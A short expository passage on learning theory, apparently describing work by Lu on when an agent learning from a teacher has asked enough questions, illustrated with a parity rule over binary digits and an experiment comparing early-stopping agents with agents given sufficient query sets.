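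Lu also asks when an agent that learns from a teacher can stop consulting it. Suppose the right answer for a number is 1 if a certain selection of its last three binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The teacher answers 0 for 3, and 1 for both 5 and 6. Two rules fit these answers, one that selects the last two digits and one that selects only the third from the end. The rules disagree about the number 1, so these answers are not enough to identify the right one. If the agent had asked about 1, 2 and 4 instead, it would have known the rule for every number.

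Here the designer can supply a sufficient set of questions, but no program can work out such a set for every possible family of rules from the family's code. An agent without one has to rely on weaker signs that it has learned enough. In one of Lu's experiments, agents that dismissed the teacher once their predictions stopped changing had error rates above the 2% target in 193 of 600 trials. Agents that asked the supplied questions learned the exact rule every time.
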